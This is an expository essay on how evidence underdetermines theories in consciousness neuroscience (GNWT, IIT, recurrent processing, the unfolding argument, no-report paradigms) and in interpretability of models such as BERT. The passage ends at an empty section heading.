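# Underdetermination in the Neuroscience of Consciousness and in AI Interpretability

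## What does it mean for evidence to leave a theory underdetermined?

Evidence leaves a theory underdetermined when it fits at least one incompatible theory equally well. Philosophers of science have argued about underdetermination since the early twentieth century, when the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic statement. It is also a practical problem in two fields that try to explain a complicated system by looking inside it. The neuroscience of consciousness seeks the brain activity responsible for experience, and AI interpretability studies the internal activity of AI models to find out how they produce their outputs.

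When a person's attention is elsewhere, a strong visual stimulus can activate the sensory areas of their brain without the activity spreading further. The prominent global neuronal workspace theory classes this activity as unconscious. A rival, recurrent processing theory, holds that the person has a visual experience as long as the visual areas are passing signals back and forth, even if the person doesn't attend to it and couldn't report it. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, presents both positions in the words of their proponents, who debated each other in 2022. The recording of the sensory areas would be the same whichever theory is right.

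The case from AI concerns BERT, an early language model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's internal activity more than 97 per cent of the time. BERT may use this information to process the sentence, or the information may be a by-product that no later stage of the model uses. The classifier would be equally accurate in either case.

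### Temporary, holist and permanent cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with an example in which someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination that adds up to $10. Looking in the bag would show which. This kind of underdetermination is temporary because the rival accounts make different predictions, and nobody has yet made the observation that would decide between them.

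The long dispute over the nature of light is an example of temporary underdetermination in physics. Newton thought light was a stream of particles, Huygens thought it was waves in a medium, and both theories could explain refraction. According to Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, the evidence didn't decide between them until the white-spot experiment, which showed a bright point at the centre of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory had predicted.

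Duhem worried more that a theory hardly ever predicts an instrument reading by itself. To derive a reading, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions about such things as how the instrument works or what else is acting on the system. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, so the scientist can keep the theory and give up an assumption. This is called holist underdetermination because experiments test a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together.

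Giving up the auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right move. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that the sun had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier worked out where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. In 1859 Leverrier faced what looked like much the same situation with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he again proposed a new planet, which he called Vulcan. Observers reported several sightings, but Vulcan does not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit without an extra planet.

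The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He argued that any statement can survive any evidence if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, even pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. Larry Laudan replied that this shows only that such rescues are logically possible, and that nobody has shown them all to be equally reasonable. Quine could answer that standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs open to revision, but Laudan's complaint seems fair for working science. It does not help much with hard cases like the search for Vulcan, though, because that search was also reasonable.

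Underdetermination is permanent when no permitted observation could ever distinguish the rival theories. Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's cosmology, which makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. Many philosophers find this example unthreatening, since a Newtonian can decline to say anything about absolute velocity and lose nothing. They also note that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher advises waiting to lose confidence in a theory until somebody produces an actual rival, which researchers have already done for theories of the brain and of BERT.

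Whether evidence can decide between two theories depends on which operations are permitted. Joshi and colleagues imagine two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never tell them apart, but a magnet will. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made the related argument that instruments improve and auxiliary assumptions change throughout science, so two theories that no evidence can separate today may become distinguishable later. But Tulodziecki points out that the defender of a losing theory can restore the tie by adjusting an auxiliary assumption after each defeat, so a series of temporary ties can amount to a permanent one in practice.

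### The arithmetic of a tie

Probability theory gives "fits equally well" an exact meaning. Call the theories A and B and the new result E. Bayes' theorem then says:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, how strongly one should favour A over B after seeing the result. The first bracket is the prior odds, how strongly one favoured A over B before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under A divided by its probability under B. If the result is equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how striking the result is or how well it "confirms" A.

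| Likelihood ratio in favour of A | Starting from even odds | Starting from odds of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 (A at 50%) | 1 to 4 (A at 20%) |
| 2 | 2 to 1 (A at 67%) | 1 to 2 (A at 33%) |
| 20 | 20 to 1 (A at 95%) | 5 to 1 (A at 83%) |

A likelihood ratio of 2 is weak evidence, but it accumulates. Five independent results with that ratio multiply to 32, which is stronger evidence than a single result with a ratio of 20. A thousand results with a ratio of 1 still multiply to 1. A field can therefore make many successful predictions without getting any closer to choosing between its theories, if the rival theories predicted the same results.

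The percentages in the table assume that A and B are the only candidates. The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts that scientists can often justify this assumption, because they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of the day already supported. His objection undermines the percentages but not the odds between A and B.

The same arithmetic illustrates Duhem's problem. Suppose theory A predicts activity in some brain region, theory B predicts none, and the scan shows none. If the scanner is certainly sensitive enough, the probability of an empty scan is, say, 5 per cent under A and 100 per cent under B, a ratio of 20 in favour of B. Now suppose there was an even chance, before the experiment, that the scanner could not detect such activity. The probability of an empty scan under A becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.525, and the ratio drops to about 1.9, so the scan is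 now only weak evidence for B. Someone who still believes A should also be about 95 per cent sure that the scanner could not detect the activity, though to others this may look like an excuse.

When the likelihood ratio stays at 1, any preference between the theories has to come from the prior odds. Laudan and Leplin argue that such a preference is often legitimate, because two theories with identical predictions can differ in support, for instance when only one of them follows from a broader theory that has done well elsewhere. Others appeal to simplicity or explanatory power. Tulodziecki doubts that these virtues can generally break ties, because real scientific controversies tend to arise when both sides have them.

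### What researchers measure in brains

Neuroscientists have several imperfect instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. It can locate activity to within millimetres but lags it by seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) detects voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects magnetic fields just outside the head. Both track activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly. Intracranial recording is precise about both timing and location, but only at the sites inside the skull where surgeons placed electrodes for medical reasons. Lesions, from injury or surgery, show which abilities and experiences a person loses when a piece of brain tissue is damaged or removed.

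Much of this work looks for a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimal brain activity sufficient for a particular conscious experience. The activity must be minimal because the whole brain is also sufficient, and citing it would explain nothing. Correlation without sufficiency would be too weak a requirement because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) points out, a conscious state also correlates with the usual causes and effects of its NCC and with background conditions such as a supply of oxygen. One of those effects is the subject's report of the experience, which requires brain activity of its own.

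Evidence from lesions also leaves theories underdetermined. If damage removes both a pattern of activity and an experience, the activity may have caused the experience or been the experience itself. If the experience survives, the damaged region may still have supported it before, because brains have redundancy and other areas can take over.

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block drew a distinction that underlies these problems. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, what it is like to see red or hear a note. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Experiments measure access, more or less directly, and researchers infer experience from it. The theories differ on whether there can be experience without access.

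### Four theories of consciousness

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene has developed since the 1990s, holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain. A widespread network of neurons with long connections selects one piece of information, amplifies it in a sudden surge called ignition, and makes it available to systems for memory, decision-making and speech. Prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is prominent in this network, though Dehaene objects that people too often mistake the theory for a claim about prefrontal cortex alone.

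Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and infer what a physical system must be like to have such experiences. They conclude that consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure, the web of ways its parts can affect one another. In humans, they locate this structure mainly in posterior cortex, towards the back of the brain. According to IIT, neurons that are silent but ready to fire are part of the structure, and no computation or function is enough by itself for consciousness.

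Recurrent processing theory (RPT), associated with Victor Lamme, divides vision into two phases. First, a fast sweep of signals from lower to higher areas extracts shapes, colours and even faces without any experience. Experience arises when higher areas then send signals back and the visual areas begin to interact. For Lamme, this does not require attention or access.

According to higher-order theories, a perceptual state is conscious only when the brain also represents that state, for example by tracking how reliable it is. Versions differ on how rich this second representation must be. Its neural basis probably lies in the parietal and prefrontal regions that support metacognition, the brain's monitoring of its own processing.

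GNWT therefore implies that the unattended stimulus was not experienced, while RPT implies that it was if the activity was recurrent. On higher-order theories, the answer depends on whether something in the brain represented the visual state. On IIT, it depends on whether the active areas belonged to the integrated structure, which a map of activity does not show.

### What researchers measure in a transformer

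Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the numerical state of any part of the network while it processes an input.

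At each token position runs a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for a standard layer, which in simplified notation is:

stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of the outputs of earlier components. The attention output comes from several heads working in parallel, each moving information between token positions. This allows the vector for "bat" to lose its animal associations when "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, transforming the vector there and often adding stored facts.

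The classifier that read parts of speech out of BERT is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies the activation vector by a table of learned weights, adds a constant, and picks the highest-scoring label. Neuroscientists have used essentially the same technique for years and call it pattern decoding. They train a linear classifier on the fMRI signal, which reflects blood flow, across many small volumes of brain, and test whether it can tell what the person was looking at. In both fields, it is equally shaky to infer that the system uses a piece of information because a classifier can read it out.

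Two other methods interfere with the network. In ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises a component, often by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and observes what changes. This is the closest equivalent to a lesion, but it is reversible. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records the activations at layer 5 while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", then inserts them into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", the inserted activations had a causal effect on it. Researchers usually measure the effect as the difference in some score, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", between the normal and patched runs. With enough of these experiments, they can propose a circuit, a subset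 of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour.

Interpretability researchers can make a wider range of observations than any neuroscientist. They can record every activation exactly, rerun the same input as often as they like and change one number at a time. Keller and Eisenmann describe the difference using the three levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr proposed for the brain: the problem a system solves, the procedure by which it solves it, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Researchers can inspect a language model's machinery down to the last multiplication. The underdetermination is at the level of procedure. A researcher wants to say that the model identifies the noun, or looks up the city, but more than one such description may agree with every number recorded so far. Identifiability is the question of whether further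 experiments would single one out.

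## Why do rival theories of consciousness survive the same evidence?

A decapitated frog with a drop of acid on its thigh will try to wipe the acid off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog tries with the stump, seems to hesitate, and then reaches across with the other foot. Eduard Pflüger, a German physiologist who published experiments on decapitated frogs in 1853, thought such well-adapted behaviour required consciousness, so he concluded that a spinal cord was enough to produce consciousness. Other physiologists thought consciousness needed the midbrain or the thalamus, deep inside the brain, and others thought it needed the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The dispute lasted about fifty years.

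*Consciousness Science Underdetermined* (Michel, 2019) retells the frog dispute to explain why researchers still disagree about where the physical basis of consciousness lies. It pairs this with an equally old dispute about whether people experience more than they can report. In 1879 the English writer G. H. Lewes noted that the feelings in our fingertips and toes become vivid as soon as we attend to them. Lewes thought people had been feeling them all along, because he believed attention can't create a sensation. The Danish philosopher Harald Höffding thought attention could work on unconscious impressions, as when someone realises much later what a speaker said while their mind was elsewhere, and his account also predicts that the feelings become vivid with attention.

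Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, described a more striking case. One morning in bed he closed his eyes and saw a white stovepipe, the afterimage of a black one he had been facing without noticing. Fechner concluded that he had seen the pipe unconsciously. But a follower of Lewes could say that Fechner had seen it consciously and forgotten it at once.

### Giving up an assumption to keep a theory

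The neurologist David Ferrier had evidence that looked more decisive, because it came from patients who could talk. Lewes believed that the spinal cord could have sensations of its own. If it can, and if people can normally report their sensations, then a patient whose cortex is disconnected from the lower centres should still report being touched. Ferrier described patients with damage to the connecting fibres. They could think and speak, but they felt nothing when touched on the side of the body opposite the damage, however hard they concentrated. In 1876 Ferrier concluded that sensation belongs to the higher centres.

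Moritz Schiff had already argued in 1858 that such an injury splits consciousness in two, with one in the brain and another in the spinal cord. On this view, the patient truthfully reports feeling nothing, while the cord feels the touch but can't report it. The patient's denial is then equally probable under both theories, because a disconnected cord can't contribute to speech whether or not it feels anything. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Ferrier's evidence no longer favors either theory.

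Lewes argued similarly when Friedrich Goltz found that brainless frogs sit still in slowly heated water. Lewes said the frogs had lost their sensitivity to temperature, and that this was no reason to think they had lost all feeling.

Michel uses the term "detection rule" for the kind of auxiliary assumption that Schiff gave up. A detection rule connects something scientists can observe with the presence or absence of experience, for example "when subjects report having no experience, they have none". Scientists can't test any theory of consciousness without one. Every science needs assumptions like this, but some are hard to give up. If a theory predicts that an object is at 20°C and several kinds of thermometer all read 18°C, someone who keeps the theory must reject thermometers, and with them a great deal of physics and everyday practice. Detection rules are easy to reject because researchers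 never agreed on them. The rules are also hard to test. To check whether people can report all their visual experiences, a researcher would need some other way of knowing what they experience, which means relying on another disputed rule.

Proponents of modern theories do the same. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under IIT, a large enough set of inactive logic gates could be conscious to any degree. He thought this refuted the theory. Giulio Tononi, who originated IIT, accepted this implication and kept the theory.

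I think Michel's history is slightly more encouraging than his argument, though.

Scientists in this field do abandon positions, but it is hard to name the experiments that made them do it. By the end of the nineteenth century, most physiologists had decided that the spinal cord works automatically, although nobody had refuted Schiff. In a recent survey of cognitive scientists, 94 per cent believed in unconscious processing, but only 36 per cent thought that experiments had unequivocally demonstrated unconscious perception.

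### What 412 experiments supported

Modern researchers have far more data than Ferrier had. In 2022 Yaron and colleagues published an analysis of ConTraSt, their database of 412 experiments from 365 articles. The articles appeared between 2001 and 2019, and their authors interpreted the results in light of at least one of four theories: GNWT, IIT, RPT and higher-order theories. One team member coded each experiment's task, stimuli, recording technique, measure of consciousness and findings, and a colleague settled the doubtful cases. The team also coded which theories the original authors thought their results supported or challenged, without judging whether the authors were right.

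Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged a theory. About a third were designed to test a theory's predictions, and 7 per cent tested the predictions of more than one theory. In most of the rest, researchers brought in a theory only when discussing the results.

The team then tested whether an experiment's design alone could predict which theory it would support. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the designs of all the experiments but one, and used it to predict the outcome of the one left out. They repeated this for every experiment, each time making separate yes-or-no predictions about whether it supported GNWT, IIT and RPT. (Too few experiments concerned higher-order theories to include them.) The program got 80 per cent of these predictions right, compared with the 68 per cent expected from guessing based only on how often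 each theory wins support.

The most informative feature was whether researchers had studied states or contents of consciousness. A study of states compares, say, wakefulness with dreamless sleep or anaesthesia, while a study of contents compares seeing a stimulus with missing it. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79 per cent studied states, whereas 73 per cent of those supporting GNWT and 97 per cent of those supporting RPT studied contents. The team also analysed state and content experiments separately, using only the experimental paradigm or only the recording technique. Just one of these four classifiers beat chance, scoring 63 per cent against a chance level of 57.

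Cleeremans points out in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the analysis, that the 80 per cent need not indicate bias, because the theories don't always target the same aspect of consciousness. But it does mean that much of the support for each theory comes from experiments whose results don't count against its rivals. For example, a difference between sleeping and waking brains can fit IIT and also be what a proponent of GNWT expected.

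The timing data are more worrying, because among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting each theory found the timing it predicted. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) implies a late neural correlate of consciousness, and recurrent processing theory (RPT) implies an early one. In these experiments, those supporting GNWT put the correlate at 340 milliseconds after the stimulus on average, and those supporting RPT put it at 228. Across all the experiments, the averages were much closer, at 290 and 246 milliseconds.

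Yaron and colleagues took every claim of support at face value, but some may be mistaken. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, use the term "cold cases" for evidence that someone has offered for or against a theory but nobody else has assessed. They compare the number of cold cases to a replication crisis. The comparison is a little loose, because the data in a cold case may be sound even though nobody else has checked the inference from the data to the theory.

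One example is Charles Bonnet syndrome, a condition in which people have visual hallucinations. In rare cases, the patients also have damage to the primary visual cortex. Hakwan Lau and David Rosenthal reasoned that these patients lack the ordinary visual states that would correspond to their hallucinations, so a higher-order representation must be enough by itself for experience. In 2014, Kirkeby-Hinrup found that one premise of this argument was ambiguous and that the argument failed on either reading.

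Another example concerns aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will. People with aphantasia do as well as others at detecting changes in a display. The philosopher D'Aloisio-Montilla inferred from this that people don't need an internal image to do well on related memory tests, which would support the view that people experience more than they can access. Kirkeby-Hinrup and a colleague found that the two kinds of test differ too much to support this inference.

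We can't judge how common such failures are from two examples, both found by an author of the article that reports them. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues say a much larger sample is necessary. They also admit that most people who know enough to check a cold case have a stake in the result.

### From a brain region to a theory

Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2021) argue in *Finding the neural correlates of consciousness will not solve all our problems* that higher-order theories could survive even if researchers agreed that the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) for vision lies entirely in the visual areas at the back of the brain. Many would count this finding against higher-order theories, because their proponents usually point to prefrontal cortex. But these theories require one mental state to represent another, and they don't require the representing state to be at the front of the brain.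 The location is an auxiliary assumption, so a proponent can drop it and look for higher-order states elsewhere. A defender of a rival theory could similarly accommodate an NCC in prefrontal cortex.

Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup describe this as a missing isomorphism, meaning that a theory's claims don't correspond one-to-one with regions of the brain. They add that the vocabularies don't match either, since theorists talk about mental states while neuroscientists record signals that move through the brain and patterns that unfold over time. There is no principled way to say where and when one mental state stops and another begins. Anyone looking for a state that represents another state must first decide which stretch of activity counts as a state, and can do so in a way that suits their theory.

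This flexibility is most harmful when theorists choose the region after seeing the results. They can limit it by committing to a region beforehand, as proponents of GNWT and IIT did for the experiment that Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. If the prediction fails, they must then give something up, though possibly only the assumption about location.

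### From a correlation to an explanation

Kriegel argues in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness* that even if neuroscientists agreed on which brain activity goes with experience, they would still have to explain why the two go together. Among the six possible explanations Kriegel lists, one is that the activity causes the experience, as striking a match causes it to light. Another is that the experience causes the activity. Tucson, Arizona, similarly has dry air and many people with asthma because people with asthma move there, not because the air causes asthma. A third is that something else causes both, as colliding particles of ice and water in a cloud cause both lightning and thunder.

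The other three explanations involve no causation. The activity may constitute the experience, in the way that H2O is water. Idealists would say that the experience constitutes the activity. Or something more basic than either may constitute both.

The main dispute is between the view that brain activity causes experience, which suits a moderate dualist, and the view that it constitutes experience, which suits a materialist. Precise timing would not settle this dispute, even though a cause normally comes before its effect, while H2O does not come before the water it constitutes. Suppose that brain state N1 is followed a moment later by brain state N2, and that an experience occurs at the same time as N2. If N1 reliably leads to N2, the experience correlates with both, so a dualist can say that N1 caused it and a materialist can say that N2 constitutes it.

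The timing of the experience is also uncertain, because introspection, the only direct way to observe it, takes time. To correct for the delay, a researcher would have to know when the introspective state occurs. That state is conscious too, so the researcher would again have to ask whether the brain activity behind it causes it or constitutes it.

Researchers could also try to decide between dualism and materialism by looking for a mechanism. Causes usually work through intermediate steps. Striking a match, for example, sets off a series of chemical reactions before the flame appears. Finding such steps between brain activity and experience would favour dualism. But dualists such as David Chalmers regard experience as a fundamental feature of the world, like the spin of a particle, and there are no intermediate steps at the fundamental level, so they, like materialists, expect researchers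 to find none.

The remaining reason to prefer materialism is simplicity, since it needs only one kind of thing and dualism needs two. Kriegel accepts that a theory can be more probable because it involves fewer events. For example, the tailbone is more likely to have evolved once, in a common ancestor of humans and monkeys, than twice. But he sees no comparable reason to expect the world to contain fewer kinds of thing. He is "not entirely persuaded" by his own argument and allows that someone may yet think of a decisive test.

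Even if he is right, most neuroscientists can keep working as they do now. GNWT and RPT disagree about which brain activity goes with experience, and they would still disagree whether that activity causes experience or constitutes it. Nineteenth-century physiologists already worked this way when they looked for the "conditions of consciousness" and left its ultimate nature to others.

### The unfolding argument

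IIT and RPT are more vulnerable to a different argument, because both make consciousness depend on feedback. Signals in a recurrent network can return to units they have already passed through, while signals in a feed-forward network travel in only one direction. IIT's measure of integration, φ (phi), is always zero in a feed-forward network, so IIT implies that such a network is never conscious.

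A recurrent network can be unfolded into a feed-forward one by copying the whole network for each time step and sending signals forward to the next copy wherever a unit would have sent them back. A recurrent network of 100 units running for 1,000 steps becomes a feed-forward network of 100,100 units, counting the starting layer. Over those 1,000 steps, the two networks produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a smaller pair, two toy networks with identical input-output behaviour but different integration (0.28 bits and zero).

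Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, build their case on four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements that rest on subjects' reports.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures what happens inside them.
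4. Researchers can't treat any particular internal activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because how such activity gives rise to consciousness is what they want to find out.

By the second premise, a feed-forward system could give the same reports as any person whose reports support IIT. The reports would match in every experiment, including those with implanted electrodes, since the stimulation counts as an input. If we believe the system's reports, IIT is false, because the system has a φ of zero. If we don't believe them, our only reason is IIT itself, which makes the theory circular. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT and RPT are "either false or outside the realm of science".

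They also cite two real networks, one feed-forward and one recurrent, that play Atari games at a superhuman level. This example is weak because two networks can get similar scores without making the same moves, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Proponents of IIT knew about the feed-forward twins. *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of the theory, describes two systems with the same function, only one of which has φ above zero. It treats behaviour as a good initial guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms, but not as conclusive evidence about machines. On this view, scientists should develop the theory in humans, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to other systems.

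Some defenders of IIT also reject the restriction on internal evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about one such reply, explains that they think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing a human with a black box. This seems reasonable, and scientists do use brain activity to assess patients who cannot respond, but it doesn't settle which theory is right. Human brains are recurrent, so a theory on which consciousness depends on feedback and a theory on which it depends on what the feedback accomplishes may agree about every human experiment. They disagree about the feedforward twin, whose reports the defenders of IIT have decided not to trust.

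Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if a system without consciousness can give exactly the same reports as a conscious one, then on integrated information theory (IIT) consciousness makes no difference to what anyone reports. But IIT's proponents rely on reports to identify the features of experience that the theory starts from. Herzog and colleagues conclude that accepting IIT means rejecting its own starting points.

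A defender might also say that the feed-forward twin is too unlike a brain to matter, since unfolding usually makes a network much larger. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) answers part of this objection by presenting feed-forward systems that reproduce a recurrent system's behaviour without being larger.

### The Kleiner-Hoel dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the trouble goes well beyond IIT. They divide the data from an experiment, *o*, into two parts. One part, such as a brain scan, describes the inside of the system, and the theory uses it to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(*o*). The other part consists of reports or other behaviour, from which the experimenter infers an experience, inf(*o*). The experiment counts against the theory if the inferred experience is not among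 the predicted ones:

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

The argument then requires two assumptions. The first is that the theory is minimally informative, meaning that for any data there are other data from which the theory would predict an entirely different experience. The second is that the two parts of the data are independent, meaning that the inside of the system could be different while the report stayed the same.

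Suppose that a woman says she sees a cat, and that the theory, applied to her brain scan, agrees. Given the assumptions, there could be another system that makes the same report but whose internal data, *o*′, lead the theory to predict something incompatible, such as no experience at all. The predictions have no member in common, and the inferences are identical:

pred(*o*) ∩ pred(*o*′) = ∅ and inf(*o*) = inf(*o*′)

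A single inferred experience can't belong to both sets, so prediction and inference must conflict in at least one of the two systems. Kleiner and Hoel call the swap a substitution. Unfolding a network is one example, and replacing a brain with a suitably programmed computer would be another. Since their assumptions guarantee a substitution for every possible report, they conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

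The second half of that conclusion seems too strong. The derivation shows that if the theory is true, each report is misleading in at least one possible system, but not that it is misleading in people. A theorist can still trust the woman's report and distrust the computer's, but needs a reason for the difference that doesn't come from the theory being tested.

The other way to escape is to deny that predictions and reports are independent. Substitutions don't threaten behaviourism, which holds that anything that acts conscious is conscious, because a system that gives the same reports gets the same prediction. But the prediction can never disagree with the report, so no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel call this strict dependency. It makes a theory of consciousness untestable, while a theory whose predictions are independent of reports is refuted in advance.

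Ganesh's *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) offers a proof that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which identify consciousness with what a system does. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which turns the dilemma against claims that language models are conscious, replies that a theory whose predictions must change whenever the inferences do escapes refutation only by becoming strictly dependent.

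Kleiner and Hoel suggest that workspace theories may also be strictly dependent. Whether they are depends on how proponents state them. If being in the workspace just means being available for report, the criticism has some force. But Dehaene's version includes ignition, which researchers can record separately from what the subject says. They could find ignition in someone who sincerely denies seeing anything, and that would be a real problem for the theory.

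GNWT then faces the other half of the dilemma, since a computer might give the same reports without any ignition. Its proponents could answer that GNWT is a theory of brains. In a brain, much of the activity they measure helps to produce the report, so activity and report can't vary as freely as Kleiner and Hoel's assumption requires. Kleiner and Hoel's examples of free variation are artificial networks and universal computers. Restricting GNWT to brains would keep it testable, but the theory would then have no implications for machines. Proponents of IIT would find such a restriction harder to accept, because they already apply their theory to logic gates.

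## Do experiments without reports isolate the neural basis of consciousness?

*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, reports that studies of the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) have relied mostly on the contrastive method. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows someone the same faint picture many times. The person sees it on some trials and misses it on others, and the researcher subtracts the brain activity on the missed trials from the activity on the seen trials. Because the picture is the same on every trial, the difference can't come from what reached the eye.

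It can come from several other things, though. Jaan Aru and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the subtraction leaves a mixture:

seen − unseen = preconditions + experience + consequences

A typical precondition for consciously seeing a picture is that the person happened to be paying attention when it appeared. The consequences of seeing it include remembering it, deciding what it was and reporting it. Only the neural activity between the preconditions and the consequences is the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). Running more trials won't isolate the NCC, because the preconditions and consequences occur on the same trials.

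The report confound arises when researchers mistake brain activity involved in reporting an experience for activity underlying the experience itself. The button press is fairly easy to control, and Dehaene (2026) notes in a lecture that responses are usually well matched on seen and unseen trials. The mental work behind the response is harder to match, because only someone who saw a face has to keep it in mind until the question comes. Dehaene grants that reporting "may add unnecessary cognitive processes" such as working memory and decision.

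This is a problem for his global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), because remembering, deciding and reporting all engage prefrontal cortex. GNWT predicts more prefrontal activity on seen trials than on unseen ones, but so does the view that experience arises in the visual areas and the frontal lobes are then used to answer the experimenter's questions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. In *No-Report Paradigms* (2015), Tsuchiya, Wilke and colleagues argued that the demand for reports had biased the search for the NCC for decades. One of them was Victor Lamme, whose recurrent processing theory (RPT) would be better supported if the frontal activity turned out to be an artefact.

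### Reading perception from the eyes

Participants in a no-report experiment don't have to say what they see. The researcher first collects ordinary reports and looks for an involuntary sign that goes with them, such as an eye movement. Once the sign predicts the reports well enough, the researcher stops asking and infers what participants see from the sign alone.

The best-known example uses binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend, although the images don't change. Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed one eye green stripes drifting left and the other red stripes drifting right. A person's eyes slowly follow the stripes they see and then jerk back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus that people aren't aware of. Frässle and colleagues checked that the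 direction of this reflex and the size of the pupil matched what participants reported seeing. They then had participants watch the stripes in an fMRI scanner without reporting anything.

Frässle and colleagues also showed a replay, in which the picture really did switch, and subtracted the activity during replay from the activity during rivalry. When participants reported each switch, much frontal activity remained after the subtraction. When participants only watched, nearly all of it disappeared, including all of it in the middle frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain. Most of the remaining activity was further back. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity had to do with introspection and action. The result favours theories that place visual experience in posterior cortex, such as RPT and integrated information theory (IIT).

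A proponent of GNWT can answer that the subtraction was designed to find what makes perception switch, as *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* explains, and that the cause of a switch need not be the basis of the experience that follows. The person sees the same stripes moving the same way in rivalry and in replay, so if a frontal workspace held "stripes moving left" in both conditions, the subtraction would cancel out its activity.

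They can also question whether fMRI is sensitive enough. Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos's group recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys with electrodes, which are more sensitive than fMRI, and could decode what the monkeys were perceiving. Nobody had trained the monkeys to report their percepts, so they weren't silently preparing an answer. In later recordings from the same laboratory, prefrontal neurons changed their firing as the percept changed during rivalry. However, Block warns in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* that brain areas are so interconnected that a sensitive enough detector might decode anything from anywhere.

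A third answer, suggested by *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), is that participants with no task to do got bored and their minds wandered. The paper notes that the middle frontal gyrus belongs to a network active in daydreaming. If so, the region served a different function when participants made no reports. Subtracting one condition from the other works only if removing the report changes nothing else, but it may also change rivalry itself. According to *Perceptual Rivalry*, attending to one percept makes it last longer, and drawing attention away from the display slows the switching.

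Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao (2020) showed monkeys a face in one eye and a taco in the other, each with a small cross that jumped independently from corner to corner. The monkeys only had to follow the cross with their eyes, and the cross they followed revealed which picture they saw. Neurons in the face areas of the temporal lobe responded to the percept, but they responded even more strongly to the picture physically present, whether or not the monkey saw it. The task kept the monkeys busy, so the boredom objection doesn't apply. But the recordings came from the temporal lobe, so they don't show what the frontal lobes contribute.

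### A classifier for faint faces

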